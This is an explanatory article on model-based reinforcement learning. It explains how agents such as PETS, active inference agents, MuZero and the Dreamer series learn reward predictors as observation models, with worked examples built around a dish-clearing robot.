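# Learned reward models as observation models in model-based reinforcement learning

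## How an agent plans with a learned model and a hand-coded reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from experience to choose actions that bring it a high total of a number called the reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions will lead to, and it uses those predictions to test actions before taking one. It has to score each future it predicts. A programmer can write the scoring formula in advance, or the agent can learn to predict reward from experience. Tschantz, Millidge, Seth and Buckley used a learned reward predictor in 2020, in an agent based on active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which agents act to make their observations match a model biased towards what they prefer. Earlier agents used a hand-written formula instead, and that design is easier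 to understand.

### States, observations and rewards

A household robot is clearing plates from a kitchen table into a dishwasher rack while a camera on the wall films the room. The *state* is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including where every plate is, how fast the arm is moving, and whether the bottom plate in the stack is cracked. An *observation* is what the agent receives from the environment at one moment, in this case a camera image. An *action* is a command to the motors. After each action, the robot also receives a *reward signal*, which is a single number, and it aims to maximize the sum of these numbers over time.

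A *reward function* is a rule that computes reward from a state and an action, usually written r(s, a). For the plate robot, it might add one point for each plate in the rack and subtract a tenth of a point for each unit of motor effort, so three plates and two units of effort would give 2.8. The designer chooses the function. Yatawatta (2024), in *Reinforcement learning*, an introduction for astronomers, gives only the general rule that higher reward should mean being closer to the objective, and sets up a small maze in which each ordinary move loses one point and the move into the goal earns 100.

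The reward signal and the reward function are easy to confuse because the function often generates the signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, describes the reward function as giving the expected value of the reward that the environment emits, which may be random. For planning, the important difference is when each is available. The robot receives the signal once per step, for the state it is actually in, whereas a planner can call the function on any state, including states that never occur.

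An environment is *fully observable* if each observation reveals the state. Chess is the usual example, since the board shows everything that matters. The kitchen is only *partially observable*. A plate behind the kettle belongs to the state and is missing from the image, and a still image shows no speeds, so a falling plate and a plate that someone is holding up can look the same. Murphy's example is an image of a door, which could match many places in a building, each of which may call for a different action. An agent in this position has to combine what it sees now with what it saw before. The agent's own learned summary of its observations, which it uses in place of the true state, is its *latent state*. (Usage varies: Yatawatta applies the word "state" to a condensed form of the observation.)

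### The planning loop

Agents can learn without a model, directly from the rewards that follow their actions, but they need a great deal of experience. Murphy mentions a robot hand from OpenAI whose controller needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to handle a Rubik's cube. A plate robot that learned this way in a real kitchen would break many plates.

A model-based agent starts by moving at random and storing what happens. It fits a model to the stored data to predict the next state from the current state and an action. To plan, it feeds many possible action sequences into the model, starting from the present state, and gets a sequence of predicted states for each. It scores each action sequence by adding up the reward over the predicted states, then acts on the best one. It stores the outcome, refits the model and plans again. Murphy points out that if the model is fitted only once,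 the planner may rely on its predictions for states where it has no data, and those predictions are unreliable. Repeating the loop helps because the agent collects data from the states its own plans lead to.

Fitting the model takes three ideas from probability. When the robot pushes a plate, the plate does not always slide the same distance. A model can express this with a *Gaussian*, the bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (a measure of spread). If the mean is 10 centimetres and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 2 centimetres, the model gives a probability of about 68 per cent that the plate slides between 8 and 12 centimetres.

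The *log-likelihood* is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what then happened. If the model gave a probability of 0.5 to the gripper holding, and it held, the log-likelihood is −0.69. With a probability of 0.1, it would be −2.30. For a continuous quantity such as distance, the height of the bell curve at the measured value replaces the probability. Training adjusts the model to maximize the total log-likelihood over all the stored data.

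*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all outcomes of P(outcome) × log(P(outcome) / Q(outcome)), and it is zero when the two are equal. If wet plates slip half the time and the model's probability of a slip is 0.1, the KL divergence from the truth to the model is 0.51. The model's average log-likelihood per grip is also 0.51 lower than that of a model with the true odds. This is why Murphy can describe model fitting as either minimising the KL divergence between the real environment and the model or maximising likelihood. The order of the distributions matters, and swapping truth and model in this example gives 0.37.

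### PETS, a planner with a given reward function

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) combined these pieces in PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"), which they described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Though now an older method, PETS is still a good example because each part does one job and the reward function is easy to see. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) list it with PILCO, which also learned probabilistic dynamics, and before agents such as PlaNet and Dreamer, which plan or learn inside compact models. PlaNet learns its model from images.

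The model in PETS is an *ensemble* of five neural networks. Each takes a state and an action and outputs a Gaussian over the change in state. Up to constants, the training loss for one prediction is the squared error divided by the variance, plus the logarithm of the variance. If a prediction is off by 2, the loss is 4 with a variance of 1 and about 2.4 with a variance of 4. If the prediction is exact, the loss is 0 with a variance of 1 and about 1.4 with a variance of 4. Training therefore favors variances that match the network's actual errors. If the variance is fixed at 1, the loss reduces to the squared error, which is the usual loss for networks that output a single prediction.

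Each of the five networks trains on its own sample of the data, which the program makes by drawing stored transitions at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The networks agree where data are plentiful and tend to disagree where they are scarce. This gives PETS two kinds of uncertainty. The variance that each network predicts reflects chance in the world, such as a wet plate that sometimes slips, while disagreement between networks reflects ignorance, such as not knowing what happens when the robot lifts its first glass bowl. Chua and colleagues found that, away from the training data, the predicted variances sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded, so they had to clamp them to the range that the networks produced on the training data.

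To predict the outcome of an action sequence, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, which Chua and colleagues call particles. Each particle uses one of the five networks, either keeping it throughout or switching at random at each step, depending on the variant. At every step the network outputs a Gaussian for that particle and the given action, and the program draws the particle's next state from it. The score of the sequence is the total reward along the way, averaged over the particles. Further into the future the particles spread apart and their average reward depends less on the actions, so steps that the model cannot predict have little influence on which sequence the planner chooses.

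PETS can't try every possible action sequence, so it searches with the *cross-entropy method*. *MBRL-Lib* (2021), a software library that includes a reimplementation of PETS, describes the procedure. The planner draws a batch of candidates from a Gaussian, scores them, refits the Gaussian to the best few, and draws again. Suppose the plate robot is choosing the strength of a single push, starting with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. If the three best pushes in the batch are 8, 11 and 14, the next Gaussian has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. After several rounds, the planner takes the mean or the best candidate. Chua and colleagues compared this method with plain random search on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using the simulator itself in place of a learned model. Five rounds of 500 candidates did much better than a single batch of 2,500.

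PETS then executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Replanning after every step limits the damage from bad predictions, but it does not make the planner optimal. Murphy describes a problem with two moves in which going down first is worth 20 for certain. Going up first leads with equal probability to one of two states. The right second move is worth 30 and the wrong one nothing, and which move is right depends on the state. A planner that fixes both moves in advance values going up at 15 and so chooses down, although an agent that could observe the state before its second move would be certain of 30 by going up. Replanning does not help here because it happens only after the agent has gone down.

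On four simulated tasks (swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a robot arm, and running as the half-cheetah), PETS took fewer than 100 trials to match the final performance of proximal policy optimisation, a leading model-free method. On the half-cheetah, it needed 125 times less data than that method and eight times less than soft actor-critic, also model-free. Probabilistic ensembles beat single networks and ensembles of deterministic networks on every task except the cart and pole. The learning curves plot the best reward so far, which can never fall, so they make all the methods look somewhat better than they were.

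### What the reward function requires

In PETS, the algorithm published by Chua and colleagues, the agent records the state, action and next state after each step, but not the reward. To score an action sequence, the planner applies a reward function r(s, a), written by a programmer, to the states predicted by the learned dynamics model. The agent therefore learns the dynamics of its environment from data, but not the reward function.

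Because the learned model does not depend on the reward, an agent can reuse it for new tasks in the same environment, which Chua and colleagues give as one of the attractions of model-based methods. If the household wants only the glasses cleared tomorrow, someone changes a line of code and the robot keeps everything it has learned about pushing and lifting. Hand-coding the reward also complicates the comparison with model-free methods, which had to learn from the reward signal which states were good, while PETS had the formula from the start. Chua and colleagues varied the model, the planner and the length of the plans, but not whether PETS had the formula, so their results do not show how much of the reduction in the data needed came from having it.

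Planning with a hand-coded reward function requires a formula for the reward and states from which the program can read every quantity in that formula. Both are usually available in simulators. *Reward Functions*, part of the documentation for the reinforcement learning library PyTorchRL, lists such formulas. For a pole that the agent has to keep upright, the reward is −θ², where θ, the angle of the pole, is entry 1 of the state. For the half-cheetah, the forward velocity is entry 8 in one simulator and entry 3 in another, so whoever writes the function has to know how each simulator orders the entries of its state.

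A hand-coded reward function can fail if the agent's observations leave out a quantity it needs. According to Gym's *Half Cheetah* page, the reward depends on the distance that the runner has moved, and the agent receives 17 numbers. By default, those numbers don't include the runner's horizontal position, according to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page, so a programmer can't get the distance from the position. They do include the forward velocity, which the programmer can multiply by the length of a time step to get the distance. Without the velocity, the function couldn't calculate the reward.

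The plate robot might instead have only a camera. Its reward function counts the plates in the rack, but a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, none of which is that count. Some images do not even determine the count, because one plate can hide another. A model trained on such images predicts either more images or latent states whose entries no programmer has assigned a meaning, and r(s, a) cannot take either as input.

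A formula written directly over the pixels could give the wrong rewards. If it counted the white pixels in the region of the rack, for example, a white napkin would raise the score, a blue plate would not, and the score would fall as the evening got darker. The original formula could still be used with a separate program that locates plates in images, but someone would have to train that program on labelled examples, and it would have to work on imagined images as well as real ones.

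For many household goals, there would be no reward formula even if the robot could see the whole state. A plate is ready to clear when the guest has finished with it, but a list of positions and velocities doesn't include whether the guest has finished. Murphy makes the same point with the video game Minecraft, where it can be hard to tell from a single state whether the agent has followed an instruction such as shearing a sheep to get wool.

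Recent work shows how much a written reward function helps where one exists. Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents the source code of simulated environments, including the rules of motion and the reward function, and the agents wrote control programs that matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far less experience. A kitchen has no source code, though the plate robot may still receive a reward signal, for instance from a person who presses a button whenever a plate lands safely in the rack. But the robot receives that signal only after it acts, and the planner has to rank actions before the robot takes them.

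## The reward predictor as an observation model

The plate robot can store each reward with the state in which the reward arrived, then train a network on these pairs to predict reward from the state. The planner can apply this network, called a *reward model*, to imagined states. A reward model has the same mathematical form as a model that predicts camera images, so an agent can treat reward as another observation.

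### What an observation model is

An *observation model* is a conditional probability distribution, written p(o | s). It gives the probability, or the probability density if observations are continuous, that an agent in state s receives observation o. For example, if a plate is hidden behind a kettle, a good observation model gives high probability to images that show the kettle and no plate.

The observation model is one part of a *generative model*, which can produce imagined histories. The other main part is the transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. For a known starting state and a fixed sequence of actions, the probability of a history is the product, over all time steps t, of

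p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) × p(o_t | s_t).

A program simulates a history by repeatedly drawing a state from the first factor and an observation from the second. The product relies on the assumptions that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that each observation depends only on the state at that moment.

The environment has a true distribution of observations in each state, which the agent does not know. The observation model is the agent's estimate of that distribution.

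In this definition, o can be an image, a temperature, a sound or a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) describes an environment that produces observations and rewards from separate distributions, p(o | s) and p(r | s). An agent that learns p(r | s) has learned an observation model in which the observation is a single number. This model returns a distribution over numbers, whereas a hand-coded reward function returns one number. A planner that needs one number can use the mean of the distribution.

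### Two agents that observe their rewards

The biased model of an active inference agent gives high probability to the observations that the agent prefers. *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a blood temperature of 37°C. No observation has a special status as reward, but standard reinforcement learning test environments supply a separate reward signal, so the 2019 agent needed a way to incorporate it.

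The design has two observation models. For ordinary observations, a network takes the state and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian. For reward, a second network takes the state and outputs only the mean, with the variance fixed at 1. Tschantz and colleagues call reward a separate "modality", as sight and touch are for a person. The agent scores a plan using the predicted reward itself, because the designers of these environments want as much reward as possible rather than a particular amount.

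The 2020 agent receives the true state, so the only observation it has to model is the reward. Its reward model is N(o; f(s), 1), a Gaussian over the observed reward o with mean f(s) and variance 1, where f is a two-layer neural network with 400 hidden units. Tschantz and colleagues call it a reward model and add in a footnote: "Formally, this is an observation model, but we retain RL terminology for clarity." In a doctoral thesis that covers the same agent, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) explains that reward was the only observation, so the reward model "doubled as the likelihood model", another name for an observation model.

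Both works give a practical reason for learning the reward: the agent no longer needs a formula for it. Millidge considers it unrealistic in most situations to assume that an agent can look up the true reward of a state it has only imagined.

The 2020 agent learns its reward "from observations" in the sense that reward is the thing observed. Its network takes the true state, a short list of numbers, as input and outputs the reward. The phrase is easy to misread as meaning that the agent works out the reward from camera images. That would also require an *encoder*, which turns images into a latent state that the reward model can use. An encoder maps observations to states, the reverse of an observation model.

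The general design from 2019 includes an encoder, but Tschantz and colleagues left tests on images to future work. The 2020 experiments therefore support the first reading of the phrase but do not test the second. *R-AIF* (2024) presented an active inference agent for simulated and robotic control tasks with pixel observations and rare rewards. The agent earned more reward and succeeded more often than leading alternatives.

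### Why the network learns an average

Fitting the reward model by maximum likelihood turns out to be ordinary least squares. For one stored reward r in state s, the log-likelihood is

log N(r; f(s), 1) = −½ (r − f(s))² − ½ log 2π.

The last term, about 0.92, doesn't depend on the network, so maximizing the total log-likelihood means minimizing the sum of squared errors. This is why Tschantz and colleagues can describe the training loss as negative log-likelihood while Millidge describes it as mean squared error. A different fixed variance would multiply every squared error by the same factor, so the best-fitting network would be the same.

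Least squares has a simple consequence when the network can't tell two situations apart. Suppose a person gives the plate robot a reward of 1 if a plate reaches the rack intact and 0 if it breaks. Some plates have hairline cracks that the robot's sensors miss. Among 100 stored cases that look identical to the network, 30 earned a reward of 1 and 70 earned 0. The network has to output the same number c for all of them, and its average squared error is

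0.3 (1 − c)² + 0.7 c².

The error is 0.3 if c is 0, and 0.7 if c is 1. Its derivative is 2c − 0.6, which is zero at c = 0.3, where the error is at its minimum of 0.21. So the network learns to predict the average reward, 0.3, although no plate earned that amount.

The value 0.3 is correct for a planner that adds up expected rewards, but the model poorly describes the rewards the robot will observe. A Gaussian with mean 0.3 and variance 1 assigns a probability of about 38 per cent to negative rewards, which never occurred. The robot would also learn the same distribution if every plate earned exactly 0.3. A network that predicted its own variance, as the dynamics networks in PETS do, could distinguish the two cases.

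Something similar can happen even when the agent receives the full state. In the running task that Tschantz and colleagues used, the reward is the runner's speed minus a penalty of one tenth of the squared size of the action. Their formula for the reward model includes the state but not the action. A network given only the state can learn the speed exactly, but it can learn only the average penalty over the actions taken in each state. Adding the action to the input would solve this.

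### The objective

A reward prediction becomes useful for planning once the agent has a way to score it. The 2020 agent scores plans with the *free energy of the expected future*. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, motivate this quantity as the difference between what an agent predicts and what it wants. For a plan π, it is the KL divergence from the agent's predictions to a biased copy of its model, in which preferred outcomes are more probable:

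F(π) = KL( q(o, s, θ | π) ‖ p̃(o, s, θ) ).

Here q stands for the agent's predictions, p̃ for the biased model, and θ for the parameters of the transition model, which the agent is also uncertain about. A lower F is better.

To get a formula the agent can use, Tschantz and colleagues split each distribution in two. The predictions become q(s, θ | π) × q(o | s, θ, π). The biased model becomes p(s, θ | o) × p̃(o), so the bias applies only to observations, which in this agent are rewards. They then replace p(s, θ | o) with the agent's own estimate, q(s, θ | o, π). Collecting the terms gives

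−F(π) ≈ E[ KL( q(s, θ | o, π) ‖ q(s, θ | π) ) ] − E[ KL( q(o | s, θ, π) ‖ p̃(o) ) ],

where E means the average over the agent's predictions. The first term is the *information gain*, the amount by which the agent expects its beliefs to change if it follows the plan. The second is the *extrinsic term*, which measures how far the predicted rewards are from the preferred ones. The preference prior p̃(o) is a Gaussian centred on the environment's maximum reward. The best plan has a high information gain and a low extrinsic term.

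These signs come from Appendix B of the 2020 paper. Equation 4 in the main text has both signs reversed, and an agent that maximized it as printed would avoid both information and the rewards it prefers. The algorithm listing also adds the extrinsic term where it should subtract it. The explanation after equation 4 and the corresponding equation in Millidge's thesis both agree with the appendix, so these look like printing errors.

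Most work on active inference uses a slightly different objective, the *expected free energy*. Millidge and colleagues show that the two objectives have the same information gain and that their extrinsic terms differ only by the entropy of the predicted observation, a measure of how spread out its distribution is. The 2020 reward model predicts a Gaussian with variance 1, whose entropy doesn't depend on its mean, so the difference is constant and both objectives would rank plans identically.

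Schneider (2021), in *Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, objects to the replacement step in the derivation. The distribution p(s, θ | o) belongs to the biased model and does not depend on the plan, whereas q(s, θ | o, π) does. Schneider shows that, if the biased model gives every state a nonzero probability, the two are equal only if the agent's plan has no effect on the state, which would make planning pointless. On this view, the information gain comes from the approximation, and free energy does not explain why an agent should explore. This objection to the derivation seems right to me, but it does not weaken the practical case for exploration.

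 Schneider's own simulated robots used an information-gain term to solve tasks with rare rewards that agents without directed exploration failed to solve.

The 2020 agent estimates information gain from an ensemble of transition models by taking the entropy of their averaged prediction and subtracting the average entropy of their separate predictions. Suppose one network gives a wet plate a 100 per cent chance of slipping and another gives it a 0 per cent chance. The averaged prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the gain is 0.69. If both networks give a 50 per cent chance of slipping, both entropies are 0.69 and the gain is 0. Information gain therefore gives the agent a reason to try actions for which the networks' predictions differ, but not to keep repeating an action just because its outcome is random.

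The reward model is a single network outside this ensemble, so the agent's information gain doesn't include what it could learn about rewards. If the plate robot knew exactly how to put a plate on either shelf of the rack, but not which shelf earns a reward, its information gain would be zero for both. Tschantz and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the agent could also represent uncertainty about the parameters of its observation model, which would fix this, but they did not do so in either paper.

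### The experiments

The 2019 experiments tested exploration and reward-seeking separately. The exploration test was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Over 100 rounds of training, the active inference agent covered more combinations of position and speed than an agent that pursued only reward, even when the reward-only agent added random noise to its actions. Tschantz and colleagues tested reward-seeking on an inverted pendulum and a simulated hopping robot. Averaged over five runs, their agent did well on both within 100 rounds, while DDPG, a model-free method, needed about ten times as much experience. They had switched off information gain for these two tasks, so it can't explain the advantage over DDPG.

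The 2020 agent used both terms together. It began with one episode of random actions. Before each new episode, it retrained the transition and reward models from scratch on all its data. At every step, the planner used the cross-entropy method, with seven rounds of 700 candidate plans, each 30 actions long.

In Mountain Car, which gave the clearest result, the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The agent reached the goal in its first episode. Tschantz and colleagues compared it with a version that used only the extrinsic term and with one that replaced information gain with a bonus for transitions whose outcome the model found uncertain. On average, neither explored well enough to perform well over the 25 episodes. Until the car reaches the goal, every stored reward is 0, so the reward model has no data showing that any state is better than another. Seeking information about the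 car's motion leads the agent to new states, including the goal.

In Cup Catch, the agent moves a cup to catch a ball attached to it, and is again rewarded only when it succeeds. All three versions did about equally well and levelled off after about 20 episodes. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that random actions catch the ball often enough to make directed exploration unnecessary.

To test their agent with frequent rewards, Tschantz and colleagues compared it with soft actor-critic on two Half Cheetah tasks, running and flipping. Averaged over five runs, their agent did substantially better, but the two versions of the paper differ on how long soft actor-critic had trained. In one, its score is from after 100 episodes, the same number their agent had. In the 2020 workshop version, that score is from after 2,000 episodes, which would make the result far more impressive. Either way, their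 agent used a model and soft actor-critic did not. Millidge later acknowledged that the agent showed little improvement on Half Cheetah over model-based agents that only maximize reward.

The last task, Ant Maze, has no rewards, so the reward model had nothing to learn and the task tests only exploration. A simulated four-legged robot explores a maze. Averaged over four runs, the agent had covered substantially more of the maze after 35 episodes than a robot that moved at random.

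Neither paper compares two otherwise identical agents, one with a learned reward model and one with the environment's formula, so these experiments don't measure what the agent gains or loses by learning its reward. The version without information gain also used the learned reward model. The experiments show that a small network trained on received rewards can be good enough to plan with, at least when its input is the true state. In these four tasks, the state has between 2 and 29 numbers, and for running, one of them is the speed that determines most of the reward.

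### Value functions, chatbot reward models and MuZero

A reward model predicts the reward at one step, whereas a *value function* predicts the total reward from a state onwards, usually giving later rewards less weight. Suppose the plate robot is holding a plate above the rack. It will lower the plate on the next step, earning no reward, and release it on the step after, earning a reward of 1. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the value of the present state is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while the reward model should predict 0 for it. The value depends on how the robot will behave. If the robot were going to put the plate back on the table, the value would drop to 0, but the correct reward prediction would still be 0. The 2020 agent has no value function, so it adds up predicted scores over 30 steps and ignores everything later.

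Chatbot developers use the term "reward model" differently, for a network trained on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. The network learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, which then serves as the reward when the developers train the chatbot. It has no earlier reward signal to predict. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. By contrast, if the plate robot's reward model predicted rewards 5 too high everywhere, the next reward would show the error.

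MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is more closely related to this approach. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict the reward at each step, the value, and the move its search would select. An encoder turns past observations into a hidden state. A second network takes the hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state, so the program can plan many moves ahead without predicting an image. The hidden state need not match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

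MuZero has no observation model for images, but its reward predictor is close to an observation model for reward. In board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with squared error, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood under a Gaussian with fixed variance. For Atari video games, where reward sizes vary widely, they found a different loss more stable. MuZero differs more from Tschantz and colleagues' 2020 agent in how it gets its state. That agent was given the true state and trained its transition model to predict the next one, whereas MuZero has to learn a hidden state that is useful for predicting rewards, values and moves.

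The results show that an agent can plan well with rewards it has learned to predict from images. MuZero set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, chess and shogi, it matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules. Of these results, the board games come closest to comparing learned rewards with given ones, but MuZero also had to learn the effects of moves, and board games give a reward only at the end.

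## What a learned reward predictor makes possible

Tschantz and colleagues explain in an appendix that they learn a reward model because it "abolishes the requirement that rewards can be directly calculated from observations or states". They did not test this, and a programmer could have written the reward formulas for their tasks. Agents that see only images provided the harder test.

There are four arguments for learning the reward. The evidence for the first two is good, the third holds better for some designs than for others, and the evidence for the fourth is thin.

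### Rewards for states the agent only imagines

At every real step, the 2020 agent's planner has to score at least 147,000 imagined states, but the environment then supplies a reward for only one real state. If the agent has no formula for the reward, it needs a predictor to score the imagined states. This assumes that rewards follow a pattern, so that a network fitted to visited states is roughly right about similar states the agent has only imagined.

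The Dreamer agents, a series that began in 2019, depend on predicted rewards even more than a planner does. Instead of searching for a plan at each step, a Dreamer agent trains two networks on imagined sequences: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which is a value function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the advantage: the actor can improve without querying the real environment for every update. The critic learns to match a target that mixes predicted rewards with its own estimates,

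V_t^λ = r̂_t + γ ( (1 − λ) V(z_{t+1}) + λ V_{t+1}^λ ),

where z is the latent state, r̂ the predicted reward, V the critic's estimate and γ the discount on later rewards. A higher λ gives more weight to predicted rewards and less to the critic.

Suppose the plate robot imagines holding a plate above the rack for one step, for a reward of 0, and then releasing it for a reward of 1, with no further rewards. The critic's estimate for the second state is 0.6, γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5. The target for the first state is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.72. If the reward model wrongly predicted 0 for the release, the target would be 0.27, and the error would affect the training of both the critic and the actor.

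A correct reward formula gives the right reward in any imagined state, but a learned reward model can be wrong in states far from its training data. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found that a large world model's imagined videos go wrong mostly where the training data are sparse. They did not measure errors in predicted reward separately, but a reward model trained on the same data would have gaps in the same places. So an agent without a formula needs a predictor, but this is no reason to prefer a predictor when a correct formula is available.

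### Rewards from images

With only a camera, the plate robot has no state to put into a reward formula. But the image and the reward are two observations of the same latent state, each with its own observation model, so the robot can predict the reward from that state without predicting images and searching them for plates.

*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the four networks that do this in Dreamer. A representation model computes the latent state from the current image, the previous latent state and the last action. A transition model predicts the next latent state without using the next image. An observation model reconstructs the image from the latent state, and a reward model predicts the reward from it. Training uses all four, but imagination needs only the transition and reward models. The second version of Dreamer imagines 15 steps ahead. At 64 by 64 pixels, the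 colour images for those steps would contain 184,320 numbers, while the rewards are only 15 numbers.

This only works if the latent state contains whatever the reward depends on. If the encoder discards information about a crack in a plate, no reward model can recover it from the latent state.

PlaNet, from 2018, used this kind of model to plan from pixels. In 2019, Dreamer replaced PlaNet's search with an actor and critic, and its second version switched to discrete latent states and played Atari games. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* that the third version, DreamerV3, outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft after 1,400 hours of its own play. It received the player's inventory as well as images, and it could craft items with simplified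 commands.

### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tests Dreamer 4 on a harder version of the diamond task. The agent had to learn from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no practice in the game, and then play from images alone using mouse and keyboard actions. People who know the game need about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to find a diamond.

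In the first of three training phases, an encoder learns to compress video frames into latent states, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the frames from those states. In the second phase, which uses no rewards, Hafner and colleagues freeze both and train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next latent state from earlier ones and the player's actions.

The second phase adds the reward predictor. At each time step, the transformer receives extra inputs, called agent tokens, that identify a task such as mining iron ore. A small network, the reward head, takes the transformer's output at these tokens and predicts the reward for the current step and the next eight. It outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of reward values, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded rewards. Apart from predicting rewards for later steps, this is the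 2020 reward model with a more flexible distribution in place of the Gaussian. A second head learns to copy the human player's actions.

Two precautions keep the task from distorting the model's predictions. The agent tokens can use information from the rest of the transformer, but the rest can't use information from them. Otherwise the model might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds. Half the training sequences show a player completing one of the tasks, so that the reward head has enough successes to learn from. Hafner and colleagues leave these sequences out when they train the model to predict video, because including them would make it overestimate how common success is.

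In the third phase, the transformer stays frozen and generates imagined play. The reward head scores it, and the actor and critic learn from the scores. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test games in which the agent reached each milestone, before and after this phase.

| Milestone | Copying human play | After training on predicted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4 | 90.1 |
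| Iron ingot | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Both agents have the same world model, so the difference comes from practising in imagination, where the reward head is the only source of reward. The gains are largest on the hard milestones. The agent also became faster, reaching the iron pickaxe in 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0. It found a diamond in only seven games (0.7 per cent), but no other agent in the comparison found any. Murphy attributes the success of training purely in imagination to a more expressive world model and large, diverse data, and notes that the model is slower to sample from than earlier Dreamer models.

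This is strong evidence that an agent can learn from rewards predicted from latent states, but it doesn't show that the rewards were hard to compute. Hafner and colleagues derived the rewards for recorded play automatically from a log of game events, such as crafting a pickaxe. Imagined play has no event log, so the reward head predicts the rewards instead. The model also has a context of only 9.6 seconds, and items in its imagined inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. These limits matter because many of the rewards depend on crafting items.

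In 2026 Hansen and Wang reproduced Dreamer 4 with 350 million parameters instead of 2 billion and trained it on 200 simulated tasks, from robot arms to arcade games. Their reward head also takes agent tokens as input and predicts several steps ahead, but these tokens encode a text description of the task. They tested the model by planning 32 steps ahead with the cross-entropy method.

On ten new tasks, the agent scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.118 for random actions. After further training on 50 episodes of human play per task, it scored 0.362. These results, from three test episodes per task, show that some of what the model learned carries over to new tasks, but the scores are low. The experiments don't separate mistakes in the reward head from mistakes in the predicted video or the search.

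### Does predicting reward improve the latent state?

The third argument for training the latent state to predict reward is that it encourages the state to keep information that matters for the task. An encoder trained only to reconstruct images will tend to keep the pattern on a tablecloth, which covers thousands of pixels, and lose a hairline crack in a plate, which covers a few. If the same latent state must also predict reward, and cracked plates earn less, then losing the crack makes the reward predictions less accurate.

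By default, reward errors are too small to influence training. DreamerV2 adds the negative log-likelihoods of the image and the reward with equal weight, but the image loss is a sum over 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, while the reward loss has a single term. Suppose each number is modelled as a Gaussian with variance 1 and the average squared error in the image is 0.01. Leaving out constants, the image loss is about 61. A reward prediction that is off by 1, the largest possible error when rewards are 0 or 1, adds only 0.5. Reducing the image loss by one per cent lowers the total by 0.61, which is more than correcting the reward prediction would. A network with limited capacity will therefore use it to reconstruct visual details, such as a tablecloth, even if they have no bearing on the reward.

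Ma and colleagues found that the reward loss in DreamerV2 was about 100 times smaller than the image loss. They then multiplied the reward loss by 1, 10 or 100 in three simulated robot tasks (pulling a lever, pulling a handle and hammering). With the right multiplier, the agents learned from far less experience.

Weighting the squared error by 100 is the same, up to a constant, as reducing the observation model's assumed variance from 1 to 0.01. This would have changed nothing in the 2020 agent, because its reward model was a separate network. But when the image and the reward share a latent state, the assumed variance affects what that state contains.

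Learning the variances from data does not solve the problem. Once each variance matches the actual errors, every number contributes one half to the squared-error part of the loss on average, so the image contributes 6,144 and the reward 0.5. Ma and colleagues make the same objection to an existing method of this kind, which treats each pixel the same way as the reward. Their method treats the whole image as one item.

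To see what goes wrong inside the model, they trained agents on one fixed set of lever-pulling data, so that only the weight differed. With a weight of 1, the model learned that the lever moves when the arm moves. In one test sequence the arm failed to lift the lever, but the model predicted that the lever would rise and predicted the wrong rewards. With a weight of 100, it correctly predicted that the lever would stay put. In all three tasks, a small network also predicted the true positions of the relevant objects more accurately from the latent states of the reweighted models.

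Reward alone is not enough either. When Ma and colleagues removed the image loss, the agents learned poorly and the results varied widely between runs. The reward is only one number per step, often zero, so it provides too little information about what is in the picture. The encoder needs the image loss to learn that there are plates and a rack, and the reward loss helps it keep the details that matter.

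HarmonyDream sets the weights automatically. For each loss L, it learns a positive number σ and minimizes

L / σ + log(1 + σ).

Without the 1, the best σ would be the average loss, and every loss would be rescaled to the same size. The 1 prevents very small losses from getting enormous weights. With an average image loss of 100 and an average reward loss of 1, the rescaled losses are 0.99 and 0.62, so a ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 1.6 to 1.

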